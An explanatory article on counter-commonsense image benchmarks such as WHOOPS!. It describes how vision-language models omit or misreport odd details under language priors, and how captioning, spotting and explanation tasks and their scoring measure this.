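# Counter-commonsense image benchmarks: do vision-language models notice what is wrong in a picture?

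## What it means for a model to notice that a picture is odd

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks use ordinary pictures, but a smaller group uses counter-commonsense images, whose visible content contradicts what is normally true of such a scene or object. WHOOPS!, a set of 500 weird images from 2023, is an early example. On an ordinary picture, a model can answer correctly either by using the image or by relying on what such images usually show, and the answer alone does not show which it did. On a counter-commonsense image, the two methods lead to different answers, so the answer is evidence of which one the model used.

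Suppose a model is shown a picture of a five-legged brown dog standing side-on on a lawn. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) includes 68 pictures of five-legged mammals, made for a counting test. Asked only to describe the image, the model may mention the fifth leg. It may leave the leg out at first but identify it when asked what is wrong with the picture. It may write "a brown dog stands on a lawn" and stop there. This is an omission, a true description that leaves out the odd detail. Or it may write that the dog has four legs. This is a prior-driven error, a wrong answer that states the ordinary fact instead of what the image shows.

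The last two should not be scored together as failures to notice, because a description that omits the fifth leg is still true, while "four legs" is false. Every description leaves something out. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), on image captioning, gives the harmless example of a caption that mentions only a cat, a table and a lamp, which is correct but omits the cat's markings and a notebook in view. Omitting the fifth leg is striking only because most people would mention it, and it is weak evidence that the model could not detect the leg.

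Papers differ in how they use the word "omission". *PatchGate* (2026) reserves "object omission" for visible things that a caption leaves out. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) applies the word to a model that answers "no" when asked whether a picture of a person holding a spoon contains a spoon. That answer is a false statement about the picture, so it should be classed as an error.

The wording of a request limits how a model can respond. A free description, the text a model produces for a neutral request such as "Describe this image", can leave out an oddity. "How many legs does this dog have?" requires the model to give a number, and "What is wrong with this picture?" reveals that something is wrong. The same model may therefore omit a dog's extra leg from a description, answer "four" when asked to count the legs, and find the extra leg when asked what is wrong, and all three test results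 can be valid.

### From pixels to words

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts that most vision-language models have. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector, often a single layer of arithmetic, converts those lists into the format that the language decoder uses for words. The decoder, a language model like those behind text chatbots, takes in the converted patches and the question and computes a probability for every word or word-piece in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the computation for the next.

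*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba built its Qwen3-VL models from finished Qwen3 language models and an existing image encoder. The developers first held both fixed and trained only the connector between them, on about 67 billion tokens (words or word-pieces, and their visual equivalents) of captions and similar material. They then trained all three parts together on roughly a trillion tokens of mixed image data and plain text.

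This procedure has no separate step that compares the picture with what is normal and flags a difference. Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but they produce it word by word in the same way. So a model can be said to "see" the fifth leg, in a modest, testable sense, if the leg's presence in the picture makes "five" more probable, even if the model ends up giving a different answer.

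### The language prior

Before the decoder is trained on any images, it is trained on a huge amount of text in which dogs have four legs. Training on photographs does little to change the resulting expectation, because the dogs in photographs have four legs too. This expectation is an example of a language prior, which is the model's expectation, learned from training data, of which answer is likely before the image is taken into account. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) attributes the prior's strength to the decoder's text training, which far exceeds its visual training in quantity, variety and computing budget.

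The name is a little narrow, because *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to expectations about common poses and layouts, which a model could learn from images alone. A prior is also not a defect in itself, since "four" is still the best guess for how many legs a dog has when long grass hides two of them.

Trouble with priors predates the current models. It also appeared in earlier work on visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" in a standard dataset. For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the picture scored 87%, partly because the people who wrote the questions could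 see the pictures and tended to ask about things that were there. A model that received only the questions scored 48%, compared with 60% for the best model that also received the images.

Models can still answer many visual questions without seeing the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four leading models on six widely used benchmarks with the images removed, and the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice items, but a high score on ordinary questions is still poor evidence that a model used the picture.

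### When the picture and the prior disagree

A small calculation shows how the two can combine. The numbers are invented. Suppose training has left a model with odds of 1 to 999 that a dog has five legs and not four. Suppose too that the picture is good evidence, so that the pixels favour five legs by 100 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is to multiply the prior odds by the strength of the evidence:

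(1 / 999) × 100 = 100 / 999 ≈ 1 / 10

The combined odds still favour four legs by about 10 to 1. The picture has raised the probability of five legs from 0.1% to about 9%, but the most probable answer is still the one the model would have given without the picture. For five legs to become more probable than four, the evidence from the picture would have to favour five by more than 999 to 1.

When a model makes a prior-driven error, a reader cannot tell from the final answer alone whether the model saw anything odd, because it would also answer "four" if the picture gave it no evidence either way (1 to 1). The calculation also does not excuse the mistake, since a person looking at a sharp picture of a five-legged dog surely has evidence far stronger than 100 to 1.

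Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum (in powers of ten, −3 for the prior plus 2 for the picture leaves −1), and researchers have looked for that sum in models' behaviour. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four models a passage and an image that supported different answers, such as a text about a grey sky with a photograph of a blue one. They then gradually blurred the image and replaced words in the passage. Their formula adds the prior, the text evidence and the image evidence, with a fitted weight on each of the two kinds of evidence. It accounted for 80 to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth. The title calls the models "biased" because the formula fitted worse when both weights were set to one, as strict Bayesian updating requires.

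The dog picture sets the image against stored knowledge, rather than against text as in that experiment. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested this kind of conflict on eleven models in *Believing Is Seeing*. They measured each prior by asking the question without the picture, and varied the picture's clarity with blur and noise. On ten of the eleven models, a clearer image and a weaker prior each made an image-based answer more likely, and the two effects were additive in log-odds, with no detectable interaction. But together they explained only 3 to 10% of the variation in answers to new items, which is too little to predict which pictures a model will get wrong.

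### Inventing an object and overriding one

Writers on the subject often use "hallucination" for any false statement about an image. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CDH-Bench*, separate two kinds. A model may invent an object that is absent from the picture, or it may override one that is present and report the normal case instead, as when it says a six-fingered hand has five fingers.

Models can invent visual details without being given a picture. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images they had not supplied, the models confidently described such details more than 60% of the time on average, including the characters on car number plates.

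The two failures, overriding what is in a picture and inventing what is not, can share a cause, however. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edited real photographs to remove one essential part, such as the spout of a kettle or the handlebar of a bicycle, and asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models correctly answered "not visible" on only 40 to 70% of the edited photographs, but were right on at least 94% of the originals. All nine chose "clearly visible" for a missing part more often than "visible but hard to see". The expectation that kettles have spouts is a likely source of the invented ones. Similarly, the expectation that dogs have four legs can lead a model to answer "four" both when an editor has added a leg, which overrides a leg that is there, and when the editor has removed one, which invents a leg that is not. The difference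 matters for test design because a benchmark that counts only invented objects will miss every overridden one.

### Five causes of one wrong answer

Suppose a model says that a dog pictured with five legs has four. It may have failed to detect the extra leg, or it may lack some relevant knowledge. Its prior that dogs have four legs may have outweighed the visual evidence. The wording of the question may have pushed it towards the ordinary answer, or the image may be unclear. A good test has to distinguish these causes because each calls for a different remedy.

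Wording is the easiest to vary. Vo and colleagues used neutral requests ("Count the legs of this animal") and also a leading one ("Is this an animal with 4 legs?"), which includes the usual number. Even a neutral question such as "How many legs does this animal have?" could be read as asking about the species in general.

A model that has not learned how many legs dogs have could count five in a picture but would have no basis for calling the picture odd, so it might pass a counting test and fail when asked what is wrong. *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by testing in stages. For a picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, it checks that the model knows the statue holds a torch, recognises the statue in the altered picture, and accepts the sword when an accompanying text says the statue holds one. It counts the model's answer from the picture alone only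 if the model passes these checks. The second check is rather coarse, because a model can recognise the statue and still be unable to make out the sword.

Human judges can help determine whether an image is clear. A badly drawn fifth leg may look like a tail or a shadow, and then "four" is a reasonable answer. In a test by Luo and colleagues, three people answered the same question as the models without knowing which photographs had been edited, and were right on 98% of the edited ones. But Vankadaru and DuTell point out that some models shrink each picture to 336 or even 224 pixels before processing it, so a detail that is plain to a person at full size may be faint when it reaches the encoder.

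That leaves poor sight and a strong prior, which are the hardest to tell apart. The pattern of errors is one clue. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5, a model from 2025, was right on 15.1% of altered counting pictures and gave the answer that fitted the prior on 84.5%. Almost none of its answers were wrong in any other way, whereas plain miscounting should scatter them more widely. But a model that could not make out the legs at all would also fall back on "four", so the pattern shows that the answers came from the prior without showing that the model could see the legs well enough to count them. GPT-5 was also right on 93.2% of the unaltered pictures, but this does not help much to separate the two explanations, because a model could answer those correctly from the prior alone.

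In a more telling test, Wang and colleagues showed models up to 32 worked examples, pictures of other animals with the correct number of legs given, before the question. The examples don't show how many legs the new animal has, so if a wrong answer becomes correct, the count must have come from the new picture. For the largest Qwen3-VL model, 16 examples raised accuracy across five tasks by 27 percentage points on altered pictures but only 3 on ordinary ones. Asked about a three-legged peacock, a model that had answered "2" now answered "3". In many of these cases, then, the models could use the visual evidence, but without the examples they had relied on the prior instead.

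The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs, and the examples brought no reliable improvement for plain shapes in groups of 8 to 16. Counting becomes less reliable as the numbers rise. The five-legged dog is near the point where this starts to matter, so when a model answers "four", weak counting and a strong prior may both contribute to the error.

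## The WHOOPS! tests: captioning, spotting and explaining 500 weird images

*Breaking Common Sense* (Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) introduced WHOOPS!, a benchmark of 500 generated pictures. Most show something odd that a viewer can notice without counting, unlike the five-legged dog. For example, anyone who recognises both Albert Einstein and the smartphone in his hand has all the visual information needed to see that something is wrong. Models have to describe the pictures, choose between captions, answer questions, say whether a picture is weird and explain why. They get no hint that anything is odd in the description task, but in the explanation task they are told that something is.

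### How the designers made the pictures

The researchers recruited 30 designers to work with the image generators Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. A designer began with a prompt for an ordinary scene containing two things that go together, such as Einstein holding a notebook. The designer then replaced one of them, so that Einstein held a smartphone, which did not exist in his lifetime. The researchers asked for replacements similar enough to the originals to mislead a model. The examples in their guidelines include lemons in a nest where eggs should be, a spoon with a plate of spaghetti, and a woodpecker making a hole in a metal pole.

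Each picture took around 25 attempts. The designer had to make sure that the intended oddity was clear, that nothing else looked strange (such as distorted objects or extra fingers), and that three other people understood what was weird. These checks make it unlikely that a model's wrong answer is caused by an unclear image. The designer also wrote one sentence explaining the oddity, which the researchers checked for accuracy. Crowdworkers then added five captions and five explanations per picture.

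The researchers sorted the pictures into 26 categories by the main expectation each one breaks. Some pictures break physical or biological expectations, such as a candle burning in a sealed bottle or a mouse hatching from an egg. Others break expectations about history (women in Renaissance dress take a selfie), art (the Girl with a Pearl Earring wears a golden hoop), diet, folklore, animals' habitats, or the proper use of things (a bowl of ice cream sits in a microwave).

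This variety makes WHOOPS! less useful for studying language priors. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) argues that it mainly tests common-sense reasoning. A model can correctly identify the candle and the sealed container and fail only because it does not connect a flame with a supply of oxygen. That argument fits the candle image, but in other images the prior seems to change what a model reports is in the picture, and the captioning results include a good example.

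### Captions written without a hint

The researchers wanted to know whether models had trouble with the pictures because they were weird or because a computer had generated them. They assembled 100 sets, each with a weird picture, a matched ordinary image (a generated version of the same picture with only the odd element made normal) and a similar real photograph. BLIP2, a vision-language model from 2023, captioned all 300 pictures, and human annotators judged the captions.

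The annotators accepted about 89% of BLIP2's captions for photographs and about the same share for matched ordinary images, but only 49% for weird pictures. All three captions were right in 45% of sets, and in another 40% of sets only the caption for the weird picture was wrong. BLIP2 miscaptioned the weird picture in 51% of sets, and in nearly four-fifths of those it described both ordinary counterparts correctly.

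One set shows ice skates. BLIP2 described the photograph as "a pair of white ice skates on an ice rink", and its caption for the matched ordinary image also mentioned ice, correctly. In the weird picture, the skates are on the wooden parquet of a basketball court, but BLIP2 wrote "a person is skating on an ice rink". The model recognised the skates and added the surface that normally goes with them. It made this prior-driven error in a free description, where it could have left the floor out.

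BLIP2 did no worse on the matched ordinary images than on the photographs, which suggests that the difficulty was not simply that the images were generated. The photograph's caption was the only correct one in just 2% of sets. However, image generators also learn mostly from ordinary pictures, so they may draw skates on parquet less convincingly than skates on ice. Given the 25 attempts and the checks with other people, this is unlikely to explain a difference of 40 percentage points.

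Some of the captions that the annotators rejected were true but incomplete. Another weird picture shows lightning striking under a clear sky, and BLIP2 wrote "an old house in the desert with a lightning bolt". The annotators marked this wrong because it left out the clear sky. They also rejected "a man in a top hat playing an electric guitar" as a caption for a photograph of the guitarist Slash, because it left out his name. The 51% failure rate on weird pictures therefore includes both omissions and prior-driven errors like the ice rink, so it is not the rate at which BLIP2 reported the ordinary fact.

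An accepted caption also doesn't show that the model noticed anything strange, because the task only requires a caption to include both of the clashing elements. For a picture of a panda catching a salmon, "A panda bear fishing for a salmon in the river" is a complete answer, and a model could write it without connecting pandas with bamboo. The 49% therefore measures how often BLIP2's captions included the odd facts, not how often BLIP2 treated them as odd.

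Automatic scores are poor evidence that a captioning model reports the odd element in a picture. Researchers usually grade captions with measures such as CIDEr, which rewards a caption for sharing word sequences with captions that people wrote. A caption that says "ice rink" instead of "wooden floor" loses only a few matching words. BLIP2 had the highest CIDEr score of the four captioning models tested without extra training, although the annotators rejected half of its captions for weird pictures. *TPCap* (2025), which presents a captioning method, still uses WHOOPS! with CIDEr and similar measures.

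### Choosing captions and answering questions

In the matching task, a model receives a picture with captions that are all accurate, and should rank the detailed ones above the vague ones. For example, "A panda hunting for salmon" should beat "A bear hunting for fish". The researchers expected a language prior to favor the vague caption, because it describes a more ordinary event. FlanT5, a text-only language model, did rate the vague caption as more likely in 85% of cases, so a model that ignored the picture should do badly.

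Models without extra training scored between 70 and 77%. The researchers then fine-tuned BLIP2 by giving it extra training on part of the WHOOPS! data, and it scored 84% on the rest. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy with every picture replaced by a uniform blank. This copy scored 94%, higher than any model that received the images. It had probably learned to choose the more detailed caption, which is always the right one in this task. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues therefore recommend the matching task only for models that have had no training on it. Even then, a model may score well because it favours detailed captions in general.

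Under the same control, the question-answering task depended more on the pictures. Software turned the human captions into questions, such as "Where are the two walruses swimming?" for a picture of walruses in a jungle. The researchers removed about 30% of the questions because FlanT5 could answer them without the picture, which left 3,374. On a measure that accepts answers with roughly the right meaning, the copy of BLIP2 given blank pictures scored 24%, while the copy given the real pictures scored 57%.

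However, these questions don't try to mislead the model. For example, "How many walruses are swimming in the jungle?" already states what is strange about the scene. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* makes the related criticism that the questions create no strong expectation for the picture to contradict. Because of the filter, a guess from the text alone is usually wrong, but a model may not have a confident guess at all.

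### Spotting the weird picture

The spotting task used 100 weird pictures and their 100 matched ordinary images, and a model had to classify each picture as weird or normal. Random guessing would score 50%. Three people also classified each picture. Their majority verdict was right for 92% of the pictures, but all three agreed on only 70%, so "weird" is partly a matter of opinion.

BLIP2 scored exactly 50% as released, the score a model would get by giving the same answer every time. Fine-tuning raised a smaller version to 60% and the largest, with about 12 billion parameters, to 73%. The fine-tuning changed only the connector between the image encoder and the language decoder. It left the decoder's knowledge of the world unchanged, so BLIP2 must already have had some of the knowledge it needed but failed to apply it before fine-tuning.

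### Explaining the oddity, and what an oracle caption separates

In the explanation task, a model writes one sentence saying what makes the picture weird, and three crowdworkers judge it. For a picture of a bride with thorns, an explanation that the thorns would cut her arms is acceptable, but "Brides usually hold a bouquet of flowers" is not, because it does not say what is wrong with thorns. The crowdworkers accepted 95% of the explanations written by people, none from BLIP2 as released, and 27% from the largest fine-tuned version.

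The researchers also split the task between two models. BLIP2 captioned the image, and GPT-3, OpenAI's text-only language model, used the caption to write the explanation. Together they scored 33%. The score rose to 68% when the researchers replaced BLIP2's caption with an oracle caption, a correct description written by a human.

The 35-point difference is the loss at the captioning step. The people who wrote the oracle captions knew that each picture was strange, and their instructions told them to include both of the elements that made it so. "Albert Einstein holding a smartphone", for example, contains just the two relevant details and leaves out the rest of the room. BLIP2 may sometimes have detected the phone and left it out of its caption, so the 35 points combine failures to detect a detail with failures to include it, in unknown proportions.

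The 27-point gap between GPT-3 with an oracle caption and people seems more likely to come from the captions or the scoring than from weak reasoning. Some oracle captions may have lacked a detail that mattered, or the scoring may have rejected sound explanations that differed from the reference. In August 2023, the researchers added results for the stronger GPT-4 and two much smaller open models, versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. By an automatic score, all four language models explained 69 to 71% of the pictures from oracle captions and 36% from BLIP2's captions. If reasoning had been the limit, GPT-4 should have beaten the model with 7 billion parameters.

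The results for different kinds of pictures fit this reading. The fine-tuned BLIP2 and the pairing of BLIP2 with GPT-3 both did badly on anachronisms and art, where an explanation depends on a date or a particular painting. Both did well on things in unsuitable places, such as a snowman on a sunny beach.

### How far to trust the automatic judge

The automatic score comes from a model judge, a language model that scores another model's free-text answer against a reference answer. GPT-4 received the reference explanation and the new one, without the picture, and labelled whether they had the same meaning. The researchers tested this method on 5,000 pairs of explanations that people had already labelled. GPT-4's labels matched the human ones for 81 to 88% of the pairs, depending on which system had written the explanations.

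The figures allow a closer look. For BLIP2 as released, people accepted 0% of the explanations and GPT-4 accepted 12%, with 88% agreement. All of GPT-4's mistakes there were acceptances of bad explanations. For the largest fine-tuned BLIP2, people and GPT-4 both accepted 27%, which looks like perfect agreement. But they agreed on only 81% of the individual explanations. The other 19% must divide equally between the two kinds of mistake for the totals to match:

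0.19 / 2 = 0.095, and 0.095 / 0.27 ≈ 0.35

People had rejected about a third of the explanations that GPT-4 accepted. As a judge, GPT-4 is adequate for telling a system that explains a third of the pictures from one that explains two-thirds. It is unreliable on individual explanations, and differences of a few points between systems mean little. The paper's text gives 9 points as the largest gap between GPT-4's rating and the human one, but its results include a 12-point gap for BLIP2 as released.

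### Later methods for spotting weird pictures

*VLIS* (Chung and Yu, 2023) attributes part of the problem to how vision-language models choose words. When the open model LLaVA was asked what was unusual about the Einstein picture, its answer was that one does not often see a professional in a field like science using a cell phone. LLaVA detected the phone but did not name Einstein, which it needed to do to explain the anachronism.

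Their method, also called VLIS, lets a text-only language model propose the words and uses the vision-language model only to measure how far the picture supports each one. At every step it picks the word with the highest score:

score = P(word, text-only model) × P(word, given the picture) / P(word, given a blank picture)

The two probabilities in the fraction come from the vision-language model, which runs once with the real picture and twice with blank ones, one black and one white. Like the 100-to-1 evidence in the five-legged dog example, the fraction isolates what the picture adds to the model's expectation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text-only model gives "baby" a probability of 10% and "rubber" 1% as the next word in a sentence about ducks. If the picture makes "rubber" 20 times more likely and "baby" only 1.5 times, multiplying gives scores of 0.20 for "rubber" and 0.15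 for "baby", so "rubber" wins. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA alone described a bird with three ducklings, but with VLIS it identified them as rubber ducks.

Chung and Yu turned these explanations into a spotting score by having GPT-3 use them to decide which picture in a pair was the weird one. Accuracy rose from 59% to 73% with LLaVA and from 71% to 80% with another model, Lynx. The method still relies on a language prior, because it replaces the vision-language model's prior with that of the text-only model. It also excludes any word that the text-only model assigns a probability below one in a thousand, however strongly the picture supports that word.

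*Don't Fight Hallucinations, Use Them* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model's errors to detect weird pictures. A 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA wrote five short statements about each picture, and a second model estimated, for each pair, whether one statement implied or contradicted the other. If the contradictions were strong enough, the program classified the picture as weird. For a two-headed camel, LLaVA wrote "The camel is in the desert", "The camels are standing in the desert", and that this was a digitally manipulated image of a camel with two heads.

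This method reached 72.6%. When the researchers asked the same LLaVA model directly whether each picture was unusual, it scored 52.5%, close to guessing. LLaVA's descriptions therefore contained information about the oddity that its direct answers did not reflect. The researchers attribute the contradictions between sentences to hallucination. In the camel example, the false sentence is the one about several camels, but the sentence that stands out most is the correct one, about two heads. A contradiction can therefore also arise because the model reports the odd detail in only one sentence. The result is also rather fragile, since accuracy fell to between 55 and 64% with smaller versions of the second model or other ways of combining the scores.

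A follow-up paper, *Through the Looking Glass* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025), trained a small classifier on such descriptions, and it scored 73.5%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of 2024, scored 79.9% with no training on the task.

| System | Spotting accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People, majority of three | 92% | Bitton-Guetta and colleagues |
| VLIS with Lynx | 80% | Chung and Yu |
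| GPT-4o, no extra training | 79.9% | Rykov and colleagues |
| GPT-3 with oracle captions | 74% | Bitton-Guetta and colleagues |
| Classifier trained on LLaVA's descriptions | 73.5% | Rykov and colleagues |
| BLIP2, fine-tuned | 73% | Bitton-Guetta and colleagues |
| VLIS with LLaVA | 73% | Chung and Yu |
| Contradictions among LLaVA's descriptions | 72.6% | Rykov and colleagues |
| GPT-3 with BLIP2's captions | 59% | Bitton-Guetta and colleagues |
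| BLIP2 as released | 50% | Bitton-Guetta and colleagues |

Most of the scores in the middle of this table are effectively tied. With about 200 pictures, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so chance alone can easily move a score by 5 points. For example, the same version of LLaVA scored 52.5% in one of the two papers by Rykov's group and 56.9% in the other, on the same pictures and with the same question.

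Partly for this reason, the group built a larger set, WEIRD. GPT-4o generated new pairs of ordinary and strange scenes from WHOOPS! examples, DALL-E 3 drew them, and the researchers kept 824 of about 2,000 pictures. People classified 82.2% of these correctly, GPT-4o 81.6% and the trained classifier 87.6%. Since weirdness is a human judgement, the classifier probably beat people by exploiting regularities in GPT-4o's descriptions of strange scenes. The lower human score also suggests that the oddities are less obvious than those the WHOOPS! designers spent 25 attempts on.

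### Is WHOOPS! used up?

GPT-4o can find most of the oddities in the WHOOPS! pictures when asked. *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) had it describe the anomalies and used a model judge to compare its answers with the reference descriptions. GPT-4o found 85% of the planted oddities, and 85.5% of the anomalies it reported were planted. Many of the others were real flaws left by the image generators, such as writing in a non-existent script, so the second figure somewhat understates its accuracy. The 85% is hard to compare directly with the 36% of 2023, because saying what is odd is easier than explaining why. Still, the change is large, and models newer than GPT-4o probably do better.

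GPT-4o did far worse on *CAVE*'s own real photographs than on WHOOPS!, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute this partly to clutter. A WHOOPS! picture typically shows one or two large objects, one of which is wrong, so a model can score high and still miss a small fault in a busy scene. The score also doesn't show how many of the oddities GPT-4o would mention if it were only asked to describe the pictures. The finding that captions fail on weird pictures in particular comes from BLIP2 alone.

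A model can also score high on an old public benchmark by memorizing it. The *Dataset Card for WHOOPS!*, on the hosting site Hugging Face, lists the captions, questions and answers, and explanations by the designer and the crowdworkers that users download with each picture. A model trained on these files could reproduce the explanation of why Einstein's smartphone is odd without any reasoning. Users must accept terms that prohibit using the data for commercial chatbots or building it into other datasets. These terms cannot stop copies from circulating, and researchers have already reused the material. Rykov's group used WHOOPS! captions as examples in its prompts to GPT-4o, and *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), a study of models' internal workings, fed captions and explanations of weird images to a language model to produce test items.

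*Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025), which includes WEIRD among its public tests, describes one way to check for leaked test data. The researchers take the text that goes with a picture, make 24 altered copies by masking, deleting, doubling or swapping words, and measure how well a model predicts the original and each copy. A model that has trained on the original should show a different pattern from one that has not, and the researchers train a detector to recognise the difference. In trials on image models, some of which they had deliberately trained on the test data, the detector ranked a leaked case above a clean one about 89% of the time on average. The method needs the model's word-by-word probabilities for a given text, which companies generally do not provide in full for closed models such as GPT-4o.

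The limited indirect evidence suggests that GPT-4o did well because the pictures are easy. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested it on 500 pictures from COCO-OOC, a set of ordinary photographs with an out-of-place object edited in, where it found 91% of the anomalies. It scored slightly higher on WEIRD than on WHOOPS!. If memorization had inflated its WHOOPS! results much, its scores on the other sets should have been lower. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the editing in COCO-OOC can leave obvious traces such as half an elephant, and GPT-4o generated the scene ideas for WEIRD.

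Newly generated pictures can still be difficult if the questions are different. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, generated scenes such as a burning ice cube or a cat towering over city buildings. They wrote five-option multiple-choice questions about the objects, their colour, number and position, and whether they were counterintuitive. Five people removed mismatched pictures and corrected questions that gave away the answer, such as one about the colour of "the green tiger". The best closed model they tested answered about 60% of the questions correctly, while people answered 96% correctly. Most of the questions are about plain facts in the picture, so a model can answer them without recognising that the scene is strange.

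## Free descriptions and riddles: whether models bring up the decisive detail unasked

GPT-4o finds most of the oddities in WHOOPS! when asked to look for them, but it might not mention them when simply asked to describe the same pictures. Testing this requires a neutral prompt, a matched ordinary image for comparison, and a score that separates four outcomes: the model says a detail is odd, mentions it without calling it odd, omits it, or wrongly reports what it would expect to see instead. Few studies do all of this. Most benchmarks ask directly about the odd detail, so much of the evidence on unprompted noticing comes from experiments with other aims.

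### How much the request gives away

Some prompts tell the model that the image contains an anomaly. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues asked models to explain the oddities in *CAVE*, their instructions told each model that it was designed "to analyze anomalies seen in images". *Seeing is Believing* (2026), a benchmark of language priors, bars its question writers from using phrases such as "what is unusual about", because a hint could weaken the prior before the model processes the picture. It also requires every question to target the odd element directly. If the odd object were on a desk, "What is on the desk?" would satisfy both rules, but a correct answer would not show that the model would have mentioned the object unasked.

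A request for a description can also steer the answer. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, collected one-sentence descriptions by asking people for their "best guess" about what was going on in each picture. The prompt contains no hint that anything is wrong, but it invites guesses about things outside the picture and includes an instruction to leave out objects that do not help explain the scene. Some omissions are therefore the result of people following that instruction.

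Matched ordinary images also help show whether a model leaves out a strange object because it is strange or because the model writes short descriptions. Suppose a model mentions the strange object in 40 of 100 pictures. If it mentions the ordinary object in the same position in 90 of the 100 matched pictures, strangeness is probably the problem. If it mentions the ordinary object in only 40, the model just writes short descriptions. *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding* shows that researchers can make such pairs from real scenes, with a small visual change that greatly alters what the scene means. The researchers made the pairs because photographers tend to place whatever matters most in the centre, where it is hard to miss.

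### Four captions of one picture

For *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) edited photographs so that one object clashes with its surroundings. In one, a large piece of ham replaces the laptop on an office desk. The table gives four invented captions for such a picture. The last column shows how much each caption overlaps with an invented reference caption, "A large ham on an office desk", according to ROUGE-1, a common measure of word overlap.

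| Caption | Outcome | True? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oddly, a joint of meat sits where the computer should be" | Remarks on the oddity | Yes | 0.11 |
| "A ham on an office desk" | Names it without remark | Yes | 0.92 |
| "An office desk" | Omission | Yes | 0.60 |
| "A laptop on an office desk" | Prior-driven error | No | 0.77 |

In its balanced form, ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two captions. The laptop caption has six words and shares five of them with the seven-word reference:

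(2 × 5) / (6 + 7) = 10 / 13 ≈ 0.77

The false caption scores higher than the one that omits the decisive detail, and the only caption that presents the ham as strange scores lowest. The example is extreme, but the scoring never gives "ham" more weight than "on", and it gives no credit for "meat".

Lin and colleagues used measures of this kind on ContraSense, their set of generated counter-commonsense scenes. Eight models captioned these scenes and a set of ordinary pictures, and every score was lower on the odd pictures, by about 1.4 to 5 points out of 100. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' reliance on which things usually appear together. That may partly explain it, but a model could lose the same points by leaving out the odd detail, or by describing it correctly in different words, such as "ice on fire" for "a burning ice cube".

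Two details suggest that phrasing affects the scores a good deal. First, GPT-4.1's score for shared pairs of neighbouring words fell by about 32%, while its score for shared single words fell by only 16%. Odd scenes call for unusual word pairs, which even an accurate description is less likely to match. Second, Llama-3.2-11B scored 29.6 on ROUGE-1 for the odd pictures and GPT-4.1 scored only 13.0, although GPT-4.1 did much better on the benchmark's questions. This is probably because extra words in a long description lower the score. The ordinary pictures also showed different scenes rather than matched versions of the odd ones, so they may have been easier to caption for unrelated reasons.

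A better method is to test what a reader could learn from the caption. *CaptionQA* (2025) judges captions by how well they stand in for the image, and its checklist includes whether a caption correctly leaves out objects that are likely but absent. A reader with only the captions in the table, asked what was on the desk, would answer "ham" or "meat" from the first two and "laptop" from the last, but could not answer from "An office desk". Unlike word overlap, this test separates omissions from prior-driven errors.

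A judge has to look specifically for the difference between a remark and a plain mention. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* had model judges rate, from 1 to 5, how well a text captures the unusual element in a picture, but the lowest grade covers any text that fails to reflect that element, so "An office desk" and "A laptop on an office desk" could both get a 1. Using four labels instead of a single scale would preserve more information.

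There is still the question of how much an omission should count against a model. Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026), in *NOBODY Was There*, use people's own descriptions as the standard. Their study is about whether captions mention a person, but the formula would work for any detail. Let h be the share of human captions that mention the detail, and let m be 1 if the model's caption mentions it and 0 if not:

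agreement = m × h + (1 − m) × (1 − h)

The score is the probability that a randomly chosen human caption makes the same choice as the model. If nine people in ten mention the ham, a caption that includes it scores 0.9 and one that leaves it out scores 0.1. If only two in ten mention it, leaving it out scores 0.8. Researchers have to calculate the score separately for pictures with and without the detail. In the tests by Madinei and colleagues, a model that never mentioned people would score 87.5% on pictures without people and 6.9% on pictures with them.

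### What people mention

This standard is useful only if people mention odd things, and several lines of research suggest that they tend to. Berg et al. (2012), in *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, treated what people describe as a sign of what they find important. They examined factors including an object's size, position and category, and how likely it is to appear in that kind of scene. Turakhia and Parikh (2013) studied which attributes dominate a viewer's impression, and give glasses and beards as examples of features that stand out because they are relatively unusual.

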